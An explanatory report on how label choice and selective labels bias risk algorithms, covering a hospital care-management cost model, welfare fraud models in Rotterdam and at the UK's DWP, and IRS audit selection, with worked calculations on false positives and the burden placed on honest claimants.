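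The figures in the table weaken the savings argument, because total cost was not the best of the three labels even for a hospital that wanted only to save money. Such a hospital should look for patients with high emergency and hospital costs, because care management reduces spending mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. The total-cost model's top group accounted for 18.7% of emergency and hospital costs. The top group of the model trained to predict those costs accounted for 21.5% and included one and a half times as many Black patients. The illness model's top group accounted for 18.2%, almost as much as the total-cost model's.

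These figures show which patients had emergency and hospital costs, but not which of those costs the programme would have prevented. Some patients with very high costs may be beyond its help. Finding out would take an experiment that enrolled similar patients at random. A vendor could still argue that predicting total cost would do best in such an experiment, but that result would be surprising given how the programme works.

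The defence also depends on telling buyers that the algorithm predicts cost. A hospital that knows this can decide whether to use the forecast to choose which patients get a nurse. In his Senate testimony, Obermeyer said that many developers present cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs", and proposed that public health programmes refuse to accept this when they pay for AI. The playbook illustrates buyers' confusion with an imagined conversation in which the leader of a hospital team, asked what the team's "risk engine" predicts, answers that it predicts risk. The word "cost" appears only in the developer's promotional material.

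### Repairing the label

The researchers approached the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients with commercial insurance, and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a new label that combined predictions of health and cost, without changing the inputs or training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

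This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, and it comes from a company that had an interest in the opposite result. It is weaker evidence that changing the label fixes the bias in practice, because the figures come from rescoring existing records. In 2019 the new label was a first step, and the researchers, who were working with the company unpaid, hoped it would build the label into a later version.

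Later studies mostly support the diagnosis. Obermeyer and colleagues report in their playbook that they have repeated the original finding with other partners, but they give no figures. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compared cost and illness labels using AEq, a metric meant to help developers choose a label before they build a model. Among patients at high predicted risk, the difference between Black and White patients was clear when the label was total cost, but not statistically significant when the label was active chronic conditions. Differences remained among patients at lower risk.

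Using illness as the label is also imperfect, because patients have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. Obstacles to care can therefore distort records of illness as well as bills. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows that a model trained to predict diabetes diagnoses underestimated the risk of actually having the disease in every group, and by more for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend checking a model against several measures of health. If Black patients' illnesses are more likely to go unrecorded, the 26.3% gap may be an underestimate.

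One organisation that worked with them wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with poorly controlled diabetes. Many patients had never had a blood sugar test, and a simple model would have treated them as healthy, an example of the selective labels problem. The organisation instead trained a model only on people with test results, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest scores. In early results, those patients came disproportionately from ethnic minorities and poorer neighbourhoods.

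Many hospitals cannot change the label, because they buy a finished model or lack the data. According to the playbook, a model with a biased label will be biased whatever its inputs. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) reports a more hopeful result. It used data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to train simple and complex models to predict cost, then tested how well each identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases. Leaving out some inputs made the predictions of illness both more accurate and more equitable. Some inputs improve a forecast of cost because they reflect access to care, and a model without them relies more on signs of illness. The released data are synthetic records that imitate the hospital's confidential ones, so the result should be checked on real patients.

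### Cost labels since 2019

On 25 October 2019, the day *Science* formally published the study, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it, the Star Tribune reported. Two US senators also wrote to large insurers. In testimony in February 2024, Obermeyer said the senators' letters had had a great impact, but that many of the biased algorithms were still in use.

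According to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*, New York's financial regulator told insurers in July 2024 to check that their data and AI systems do not discriminate unfairly, and to look for a less biased alternative if they find a disproportionate effect on some group. The instruction concerns underwriting and pricing, so it would not obviously cover a hospital's list of patients for a care programme.

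Outsiders cannot easily tell how many hospitals still choose patients by predicted cost in 2026, particularly if vendors describe cost as need. The financial motive remains. In a 2026 interview for *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn*, a podcast from the health policy research organisation KFF, the head of Optum listed fewer hospital stays and lower total cost among the results of its care model, along with quality ratings and patient satisfaction. These results do not show which label Optum's current models use.

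The largest known use of a cost label is in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, where the label is meant to predict the cost of care rather than stand in for illness. Medicare pays private insurers over $450 billion a year to cover more than half of its members. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* explains that the payment formula uses historical data to predict each member's spending from demographic details and diagnoses. If some groups received too little care in the past, the formula carries that low spending into today's payments for their care. Adding markers for marginalised groups to the inputs can reinforce the gap, because the model can then link those groups directly to lower spending.

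Researchers also continue to build cost models. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (2024) describes one that predicts costs, emergency visits and hospital stays for patients on Medicaid, the public scheme for people with low incomes. The model's developers checked the cost predictions for bias by comparing predicted with actual costs for each racial and ethnic group, a test that Impact Pro's cost model would have passed. Nearly a third of health insurers do not regularly test their models for bias, according to Insurance Business' *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight*.

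## How fraud models decide whom to investigate

A health insurer has a bill for every patient it covers, but a benefits office finds out whether a claim is fraudulent only if someone investigates it. Fraud models therefore learn from cases that officials already thought worth checking, which may not resemble the claims the models later score.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a trained model of this kind in Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people on low incomes. New claimants who cannot manage until their first payment can request an advance, which they later repay. According to DWP's official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP trains the model on details of past claims, using the outcomes of earlier requests as the label. The model gives each new request a probability of fraud. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the evidence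 and approves or declines the payment. DWP does not tell the employee the score, or that a model picked the case. The employee's decision becomes another outcome that a later version of the model can learn from.

The label here is an official's decision, which is only a proxy for fraud. If an employee wrongly turns down an honest request, the refusal is recorded as a fraud that the model correctly caught. A label can also combine different kinds of conduct. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed a welfare fraud model in Rotterdam, found that the city's label covered both accidental and deliberate breaches of the rules.

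A flag does not always lead to an investigation. In Copenhagen, officials pursue only 13% of the cases that Denmark's national data-mining unit sends them, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023).

### Why most flagged people can be innocent

Suppose an agency has 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its model catches 60% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

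| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,100 | 93,900 | 100,000 |

The model flags 6,100 people, about 20% of whom committed fraud. It wrongly flags only one honest claimant in twenty, but honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so these errors make up most of the list. The agency could truthfully say that its model clears 95% of honest claimants and is ten times better than picking names at random, and a critic could truthfully say that it is wrong about four of every five people it flags.

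Precision therefore depends heavily on the base rate, which people dispute. Lighthouse Reports found that consulting firms, which often sell these systems, put welfare fraud at close to 5% of spending, while some national auditors put it between 0.2% and 0.4%. Rotterdam found something wrong in about 21% of random checks, partly because it counted honest mistakes. The first two figures are shares of money and the last is a share of people, so they are not directly comparable, but they give an idea of the range. The next table applies the same model to several base rates.

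| Base rate | People flagged, out of 100,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 5,165 | 3.5% |
| 2% | 6,100 | 20% |
| 5% | 7,750 | 39% |
| 21% | 16,550 | 76% |
| 50% | 32,500 | 92% |

The last row matters because agencies often have, as Rotterdam did, a file of past investigations in which about half the people had done something wrong. A model's precision could fall from 92% on such a file to 20% or less when the agency applies it to everyone.

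### What an investigation is worth

An agency that cares only about money can work out which cases to investigate. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is fraudulent, *A* the money the agency saves if it catches the fraud, and *c* the cost of the staff time. The agency pays *c* whatever it finds, but saves *A* only if the claim is fraudulent. An investigation therefore saves *pA* on average, and it is worth doing if

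*pA* > *c*

If *A* is £3,000 and *c* is £150, the agency should investigate every claim with more than a 5% chance of being fraudulent.

This rule gives no weight to what an investigation does to an honest claimant, who may lose days to paperwork or go without money while the agency decides. Call that burden *h*. It falls on someone only if the claim is honest, which has a chance of 1 − *p*, so the rule becomes

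*pA* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p* > (*c* + *h*) / (*A* + *h*). If *h* is £500, the cut-off is 650 / 3,500, or about 19%. Investigating a claim with a 10% chance of being fraudulent saves £300 on average, twice the £150 cost in staff time. But the 90% chance of imposing a £500 burden on an honest person adds £450, which brings the total cost to £600.

On these figures, the agency saves £3.6 million from the 6,100 people flagged above and spends £915,000 on staff, so it is almost £2.7 million better off. The burden on the 4,900 honest people comes to £2.45 million, nearly as much as the agency gains. If *h* were £550 instead of £500, the burden would exceed the gain.

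The agency could avoid much of this harm and still use the model. Precision is an average, so a list that is 20% fraudulent may include some claims with a 60% chance of fraud and many with a 6% chance. Under the first rule, the agency investigates the 6% claims because each one saves £180 on average and costs £150 to investigate. Under the second rule, it would drop them and lose very little money.

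Officials can fairly object that *A* is too low in this example, because investigations may also deter cheating. If so, the agency should count that benefit and accept a lower cut-off. Officials can also fairly object that nobody knows the value of *h*, but leaving it out sets it to zero, which is surely wrong for anyone who loses income during an investigation. Annika Jacobsen, the head of Denmark's data-mining unit, defended its work by asking a reporter whether it is really a violation to be "in the stomach of the machine". The formula is compatible with this view of scoring, since *h* arises only when somebody acts on the score.

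Official advice in the UK is close to the first rule. In *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025), the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, advises agencies to employ the number of investigators that gives the highest return after staff costs. It also advises them to reduce false positives so that staff have fewer correct cases to review, which treats a false positive as part of *c*. The watchdog separately recommends encouraging public bodies to report how their analytics affect different groups of people, but its account of how to maximise returns does not include the burden on those people.

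### Who pays for a false alarm

A shop has a financial reason to care about *h*. Suppose an online shop sells goods for £100 that cost it £80. It loses £80 if it accepts a fraudulent payment and £20 in profit if it blocks an honest one (a "false decline"). Considering only this sale, it should block any payment with more than a 20% chance of being fraudulent. But some honest customers whose payments are blocked will never return. If each false decline has a 30% chance of losing a customer who would have brought in another £200 of profit, it costs a further £60 on average, and the cut-off rises to 50%.

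Some commercial practice fits this reasoning. The National Audit Office describes a risk-scoring service called ThreatMetrix, whose business users choose which warning signs block a transaction automatically and which lead to further checks. It also found private organisations that let low-risk transactions through automatically, which is quicker for customers and cheaper for the firm. But none of its examples includes the number of honest customers a firm turned away, so they do not show how much protection the fear of losing business provides.

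That protection would be weakest for customers who bring in little profit. A bank that wrongly closes an account with £40 in it loses almost nothing, but the account holder may have nowhere to receive their wages.

People on benefits cannot switch to another provider, so an agency that wrongly suspends their payments loses no revenue. The UK's tax authority, HMRC, wrongly suspended payments to over 8,000 eligible Child Benefit claimants after matching its records with travel data, without using a trained model. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, HMRC calculated savings of £60 million and by April 2026 had paid £3,200 in compensation, less than 40p for each of these claimants. HMRC also had to apologise, answer thousands of calls and change its process, so the errors had consequences for HMRC, but only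 after the harm had occurred.

### Learning only from people already investigated

The cut-off is only as good as the estimate of *p*, which selective labels can distort. Lighthouse Reports gives an example of how this could happen without any intent to discriminate. Some of Rotterdam's past cases came from anonymous tips, and others from "theme" investigations of a whole group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Suppose tips uncover fraud more often than theme investigations do, and a larger share of the women in the file than of the men were investigated because of tips. In the table, men and women commit fraud at the same rate, and the city has investigated 200 of each.

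| | Cases from tips (40% fraudulent) | Cases from themes (10% fraudulent) | Fraud found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 150 | 50 | 65 of 200 |
| Men | 50 | 150 | 35 of 200 |

A model trained on this file would estimate that women are nearly twice as likely as men to commit fraud, although the whole difference comes from how the city chose its cases.

Acting on a fraud model's predictions can make the next set of records more misleading. Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal rates of fraud. An office investigates 60 people in North and finds six frauds, and investigates 40 in South and finds four. If its model only counts the frauds found in each district, it rates North as higher risk. The office carries out all of next year's 100 investigations in North and finds ten frauds. It finds none in South because it investigated nobody there, so the new records seem to confirm the model's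 prediction. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's decisions produce the evidence for its later predictions.

A better model would divide the frauds found by the number of investigations, which gives a rate of 10% in both districts. But its estimate could still be wrong by chance. If the 40 investigations in South had found only one fraud, the model would estimate the rate there at 2.5%, and an office with a 5% cut-off would stop investigating, so it would get no new cases to correct the estimate. An overestimate is less persistent, because the office keeps investigating and the extra cases bring the estimate down.

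Random checks can break the loop because they include people the model would not have flagged. An insurer interviewed by the National Audit Office tested a voice-analysis tool on claims it had not previously flagged as risky and found that 17 out of a sample of 100 were fraudulent.

But random checks look like a waste of money under the rule *pA* > *c*. At a base rate of 2%, a random investigation saves £60 on average and costs £150. It also provides information that keeps the model accurate, but this year's savings do not include that benefit. Random checks also burden honest people, which makes the checks harder to justify when investigations are harsh.

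### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam used a trained model to choose welfare recipients for investigation between 2017 and 2021. The consulting firm Accenture developed the first version, and the city took over in 2018. Lighthouse Reports and its partners made more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city that gave them both the code and the trained model. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds but accidentally left it in the source code of some charts.

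The city had trained the model on 12,707 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), an article from the joint investigation by WIRED and Lighthouse Reports. Each year the model scored about 30,000 people, and the city investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores. It chose most of its other cases in other ways, such as by theme or at random.

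The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, the length of a person's last relationship, whether they played sports, and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people using up to nine questions. Each new tree corrected some of the errors of the earlier ones. Nobody could have predicted from the list of inputs alone how the model would treat a particular person.

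The reporters therefore ran two kinds of test. First they compared the scores of actual groups in the training data, such as parents and people without children. Then they changed one characteristic and kept everything else the same, for instance by making everyone a woman in one copy of the data and a man in another. The two tests can give very different results. Parents were about 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall, but making everyone a parent of one child raised the share at high risk by only 9%. Most of the difference therefore came from other characteristics that parents tend to share.

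| Comparison | How many times as likely to score as high risk | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch compared with good Dutch | 2.2 | Changed only these characteristics |
| Women compared with men | 1.25 | Changed only this characteristic |
| People in financial difficulty compared with others | More than 2 | Compared actual groups |
| Mothers in financial difficulty compared with men with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 | Changed only these characteristics |
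| Migrant mothers compared with single Dutch men | More than 5 | Changed only these characteristics |

These results show what raised a person's score, but not whether the increase was justified. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that some groups may break the rules more often, which its reporters could not check because their data did not show who had committed fraud. Some of their hypothetical people may also have had characteristics that rarely occur together.

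The evidence of a fault is stronger for the model's treatment of age, which was by far its most important input. The model gave younger people higher scores. About 7% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients were under 27, so a representative training set would have contained about 880 of them, but the actual one contained 52. The higher scores for young people were therefore based on very few examples, and nobody knows how officials chose them.

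The model was also not very accurate. The city's evaluation found it 50% better than choosing people at random. If that refers to precision, investigators would have found something wrong with about 32% of the people it flagged, compared with 21% in random checks. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the results for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". This is somewhat harsh if the city's figure is right, but roughly two-thirds of the people flagged would still have done nothing wrong, and many of the rest may have made small mistakes.

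The model flagged Pepita Ceelie, a 61-year-old with a chronic illness. She had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday, and the city took more than five months to close the case without finding any wrongdoing. When she entered her details into the reporters' reconstruction of the model, changing the sex from male to female raised her score by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

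People also suffered when officials chose the cases. The city investigated a man the article calls Oran because it was checking single men. It said it would withhold €6,000 from his benefits over loans from a relative, and refunded the money after he won in court in 2021. His case suggests that replacing the model with human judgement would not have been enough to protect honest claimants, because the investigations themselves were so punishing.

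Annemarie de Rotte, the director of the city's income department, said human consultants always assessed the people the model flagged and made the final decision about their benefits. The city also argued that checks help claimants by catching changes in their circumstances early, before overpayments grow, and that they can reveal underpayments too. The city's argument is a reasonable case for checking claims, but it would apply equally to random checks.

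Accounts of why the city stopped using the model differ in emphasis. The Pulitzer Center article points to Rotterdam's Court of Audit, which found that some inputs risked biased results and that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The court also criticised the city for never evaluating whether its algorithms were better than the human systems they replaced. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own checks had found bias, which it could not remove even after changing the inputs four times. The city's code had long contained a test for groups that appeared too often among the highest scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the test. In 2023, Rotterdam was randomly choosing people to investigate while it worked on a new model.

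### The UK's model for Universal Credit advances

When DWP began accepting applications for advances online, it received about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth between £100 million and £150 million. It then introduced several controls, including its advances model, which has been in use since 2021. The campaign group Big Brother Watch estimates in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model scores around one million people a year.

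The model's measured savings are small. In a letter to MPs, Schofield (2025), then the department's most senior official, put the direct saving at less than £5.0 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that the model flagged and staff rejected (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). That is at most about £1.7 million a year, from a scheme that paid out £0.8 billion in 2024–25. The model's cost is unknown, and DWP did not say whether it had paid for itself when Trendall (2026) asked (*What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The department spent about £70 million over three years on advanced analytics, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, but this covers much more than the model.

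Schofield argued that better controls had indirectly prevented far more fraud. Estimated losses on advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25. Those ranges overlap, but both use a wider definition of fraud than the original estimate of £100–150 million over 18 months, so losses have very probably fallen a lot since the initial failure. Nobody has shown how much of that fall the model caused. DWP introduced other controls too, and Schofield acknowledged that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many requests are fraudulent.

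DWP does use random checks to test the model. It sends staff a random selection of low-risk requests along with high-risk ones, and reports that the model is 2.9 times better at finding fraud than this mixed sample. The model's precision also depends on the base rate of fraud. If 2% of requests were fraudulent, a model 2.9 times better than chance would be wrong about 94% of the people it flagged. At 7.5%, the top of DWP's latest estimate when expressed as a share of the money paid out, it would be wrong about 78%.

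The Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), is the main evidence on how the model treats different groups. It compares how often the model referred people in each group to staff with how often those referrals were "correct", meaning that an employee refused the advance. It measures age groups against people aged 35 to 44, and every other group against its opposite.

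| Group | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Not a UK national | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Claiming as a couple | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but staff upheld referrals of the older group about half as often. People over 65 had a relative chance of referral of 49, but they made up 0.1% of the data, and DWP advises caution about that figure. DWP concluded that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" for some age groups and promised to retrain it.

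The result for nationality is harder to judge. Staff upheld referrals of UK nationals and other nationals at almost the same rate, so by that measure the model was equally accurate for both. But it referred other nationals more than twice as often, so honest applicants in that group were also more than twice as likely to be checked. DWP treated this as another reason to retrain the model.

DWP was less concerned about couples because both of their figures were below 1, and it counts a result as good when the two figures are on the same side of 1. This is a weak test, because the model passed it even though it referred couples nearly as often as single people and those referrals were correct only a quarter as often. If 20% of referrals of single people were correct, only about 5% of referrals of couples would be, which suggests that the model should have referred far fewer couples.

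The assessment does not cover race, sex or most other characteristics protected by equality law, because too few of the people flagged had answered DWP's optional questions about these characteristics. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis, which campaigners obtained under freedom of information law, also found statistically significant disparities, including for disability and marital status.

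DWP's defence is stronger than its savings figures suggest. Before it had the model and other data-driven controls, it required every claimant to attend an appointment before receiving an advance, so targeted checks may spare many honest people some trouble. The median delay was one day for claimants whom the model flagged and staff then approved. An employee makes every decision, and anyone refused an advance can apply again and does not automatically lose their Universal Credit claim. DWP also points out that fraudsters lie about who they are. If they often pose as older people, for example, the model may flag older people even if older people are no less honest than anyone else.

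*h* is probably small for most honest applicants on these figures, though a day without money can matter to someone who needs an advance to buy food. The median also leaves out honest people whose requests staff wrongly refused, because DWP counts each of them as a correct referral. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, questions whether the tool is proportionate given the small direct savings.

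Later evidence should be in the effectiveness assessment that the Department for Work and Pensions (2026) sent to the Public Accounts Committee in July 2026 and the committee published in September. In October, the department told an MP in a written answer, *Social Security Benefits* (UK Parliament, 2026), that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The department may be distinguishing between investigating a claim and reviewing a request for an advance. It gave none of the figures by protected group that the MP had asked for.

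### A larger test in Universal Credit

In November 2026 DWP was testing a second model on live Universal Credit claims to help choose cases for its Targeted Case Reviews, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. These reviews check whether existing claimants receive the right amount. DWP carries out over a million a year, affecting far more people than the advances model flags, and claimants have 14 days to produce evidence that may be years old, according to Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*.

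DWP says staff will decide every case and that it must keep some of the model's criteria secret to protect the benefit system. Its new permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, worries that historical data could introduce bias. It also found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error, so about four in five reviews are unnecessary.

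Between 2022–23 and 2024–25, DWP reviewed about 1.15 million cases and estimated that it had saved £581 million, or about £505 per review. It expected to save a similar amount by preventing future overpayments on the same claims. If a review costs £150 in staff time, as in the invented example, and 79% of reviews find nothing wrong, a rough calculation using the earlier formula suggests that the programme does more good than harm as long as the average burden on a correctly paid claimant is below about £450, or about £1,090 with the future savings included. The reviews may well do more good than harm on average, but those least likely to find an error would not.

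A good model could also reduce the burden on claimants. At the current rate, a million reviews find 210,000 errors and trouble 790,000 people whose payments were correct. If a model doubled the success rate to 42%, DWP could find the same number of errors with half as many reviews, and trouble 290,000 people unnecessarily instead of 790,000. It could instead carry out as many reviews as now, or more, and recover more money. DWP's targets favour the second option, because it has committed to £14.6 billion of gross savings from its work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31. Gross savings exclude staff costs and the burden on claimants, so any review that might find an overpayment could count towards the target.

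## Choosing which wrongdoing to look for: experiments on US tax audits

A tax authority can look for several kinds of wrongdoing. People hide income, exaggerate expenses and claim credits they aren't entitled to, often by mistake. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits only about one individual tax return in 190, so it has to decide which errors matter most before any model can rank the returns.

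*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) defines the audit problem as choosing the taxpayers whose audits will recover the most unpaid tax within a given budget. Suppose a tax office is considering these three people.

| | Chance of an error | Tax owed if there is one | Expected amount | Cost of the audit | Expected return per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
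| Care worker | 90% | $500 | $450 | $50 | $9 |
| Taxi driver | 60% | $3,000 | $1,800 | $100 | $18 |
| Consultant | 30% | $40,000 | $12,000 | $2,000 | $6 |

An office that wants to be right as often as possible audits the care worker. One that wants the most money from a single audit picks the consultant, and one that wants the most money per dollar spent picks the taxi driver. All three audits should bring in more than they cost, so they all meet the previous section's rule (investigate whenever the expected saving exceeds the cost).

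The best choice depends partly on whether time or money is scarce. If the office has time for only one audit, auditing the consultant brings in the most. If it has $2,000 to spend and there are enough similar taxi drivers, it can audit 20 of them and expect $36,000, three times as much as from the consultant. But it would then trouble 20 people instead of one, and about eight of them would owe nothing.

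### A credit that the IRS checks by post

Much of the argument about IRS audits concerns the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports people in low-paid work. It is refundable, so the government pays out any credit beyond a person's tax bill. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) puts its cost at $64 billion a year for about 31 million households. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 to a family with three or more children. To claim for a child, a taxpayer must be related to the child in one of several listed ways and live with them for more than half the year. A stepfather can qualify, but a man supporting his unmarried partner's child generally cannot.

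The main program for choosing which EITC returns to audit is the Dependent Database. Its rules flag a return, and a machine-learning model then gives it a risk score, according to the technology news site FedScoop. The IRS conducts 94% of its audits of EITC claimants by post. It sends a letter asking for evidence, and generally disallows the claim if it gets no reply in time. About two-thirds of these audits take place before the refund goes out, so the family has to wait for the money. An audit costs the IRS an average of $23.09 for an EITC return without much business income, and $369.70 for one with substantial business income.

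Postal audits also look more successful than they are. The IRS judges how well it selects returns by the "no-change rate", the share of audits that produce no extra revenue. According to *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the IRS counts an unanswered letter as a change, as if the audit had found an error. Black and colleagues cite a study in which up to 75% of postal EITC audits went against the claimant because the mail was undeliverable or the reply was missing or insufficient. The no-change rate therefore partly measures who answers letters. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond. GAO warned that because the IRS uses past results to plan future audits, it could end up auditing more of the types of return whose filers tend not to reply.

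### What random audits make possible

Ordinary audits also suffer from selective labels, because the IRS learns the truth only about the returns it picked. Both studies avoid this by using the National Research Program, in which the IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers almost line by line. The sample contains 71,878 returns from 2010 to 2014. Researchers can treat the audit results as what each taxpayer owes, apply competing rules for choosing whom to audit, and add up what the IRS would have found under each rule. Even these audits miss some evasion by people with very high incomes, so the experiments may understate what the IRS would gain by auditing them.

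### Estimating a disparity without knowing anyone's race

Elzayn and colleagues examined about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 ordinary audits. The IRS does not record race, so they used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person was Black. They then used these probabilities to calculate audit rates in two ways.

The first is a weighted average, in which someone with a 70% chance of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. If *b* is that probability, and *Y* is 1 for an audited return and 0 for any other, the estimated audit rate for Black taxpayers is

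Σ*bY* / Σ*b*

The estimated audit rates were 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a ratio of 2.9. The method understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more than non-Black taxpayers with similar names and neighbourhoods, because it attributes some of the Black taxpayers' audits to non-Black taxpayers.

The second method fits a straight line to audit rates at different values of *b* and compares the line's values at *b* = 1 and *b* = 0, which gave a ratio of 4.7. That ratio overstates the gap if people with typically Black names and neighbourhoods face more audits whatever their race, perhaps because they are poorer. If both biases are present, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues found signs of both biases when they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include race.

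The researchers concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, which attracts audits, but in the main breakdown this difference in claiming explained only about a fifth of the gap. Most of the gap arose among EITC claimants, where Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. SIEPR, the Stanford institute that published an early version of the study, reports in *IRS disproportionately audits Black taxpayers* that Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but received 43% of EITC audits. Deliberate discrimination is an unlikely cause, since software chooses most of these returns and does not use race as an input.

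### Overclaimed credits or all unpaid tax

Black claimants tended to underreport more tax than other claimants, but this does not explain the gap in audit rates, because the IRS still audited Black claimants more often than others who had underreported similar amounts.

Elzayn and colleagues then tested two objectives on the EITC claimants in the random sample, auditing 1.45% of them, as the IRS did in 2014. One counts only money lost through overclaims of the EITC and two other refundable credits, while the other counts all underreported tax, including tax on hidden income. For each objective, they selected returns first by the true amounts, as the IRS could if it knew them, and then by the predictions of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The audit rates below use the weighted-average method.

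| How returns were chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per audited return | Audited returns with underreported business income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the IRS in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – | – |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 | 31% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 | 27% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 | 84% |
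| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 | 86% |

Changing the objective reversed the disparity, although the taxpayers, the data and the type of model stayed the same. The model designed to detect credit overclaims produced audit rates close to the IRS's own. The IRS keeps its algorithm confidential, but this similarity supports the description in public documents of the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who do not qualify for credits.

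The two objectives favour different mistakes. A credit has a maximum value, and the biggest overclaims usually involve a child the taxpayer had no right to claim. The random audits found such errors on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants'. Elzayn and colleagues did not investigate why, but suggest that lower marriage rates among Black Americans contribute, because of how the rules treat unmarried couples.

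There is no limit to how much business income a taxpayer can hide. Some EITC claimants earn a good living from a business but report so little income that they seem to qualify. Suppose one of them underpays by $15,000, of which $3,000 is EITC. The first objective counts only the $3,000, so this person may rank below a parent who wrongly claimed $5,000 for a child. Non-Black claimants were about four times as likely as Black claimants to be among the 1% of underreporters who hid the most business income.

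Looking for all underreported tax also finds more money. When returns were chosen using predictions, this approach found about 70% more per audit, but the share of audited returns with substantial business income rose from 3% to 93%. At the average costs given earlier, an audit would cost about $345 instead of $33, so the IRS would spend an extra $312 to find about $4,200 more. That seems well worth the money, even though the $4,200 is what auditors would assess, and appeals and unpaid debts could reduce the amount collected. The obstacle is staffing, because business audits take more time and expertise. Elzayn and colleagues expect that the IRS would have to audit fewer EITC claimants, at least at first.

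The objective explains only part of the disparity. The IRS's audit rate for Black claimants was 1.96 percentage points above the rate for others, compared with 1.08 points when the researchers selected by true credit overclaims. Poor data may account for some of the difference. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a claimant is a child's parent, and the father's details are missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers. Better records would help, but even if the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed, it would have selected Black claimants at nearly twice the rate of others under the credit objective.

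### Whether people owe tax, or how much

Black and colleagues studied taxpayers at all income levels. In 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than almost anyone else with an income below $1 million, although random audits showed that misreporting becomes more common as income rises. This may have been because the IRS used old-fashioned models, so the researchers tested whether better ones would correct the pattern.

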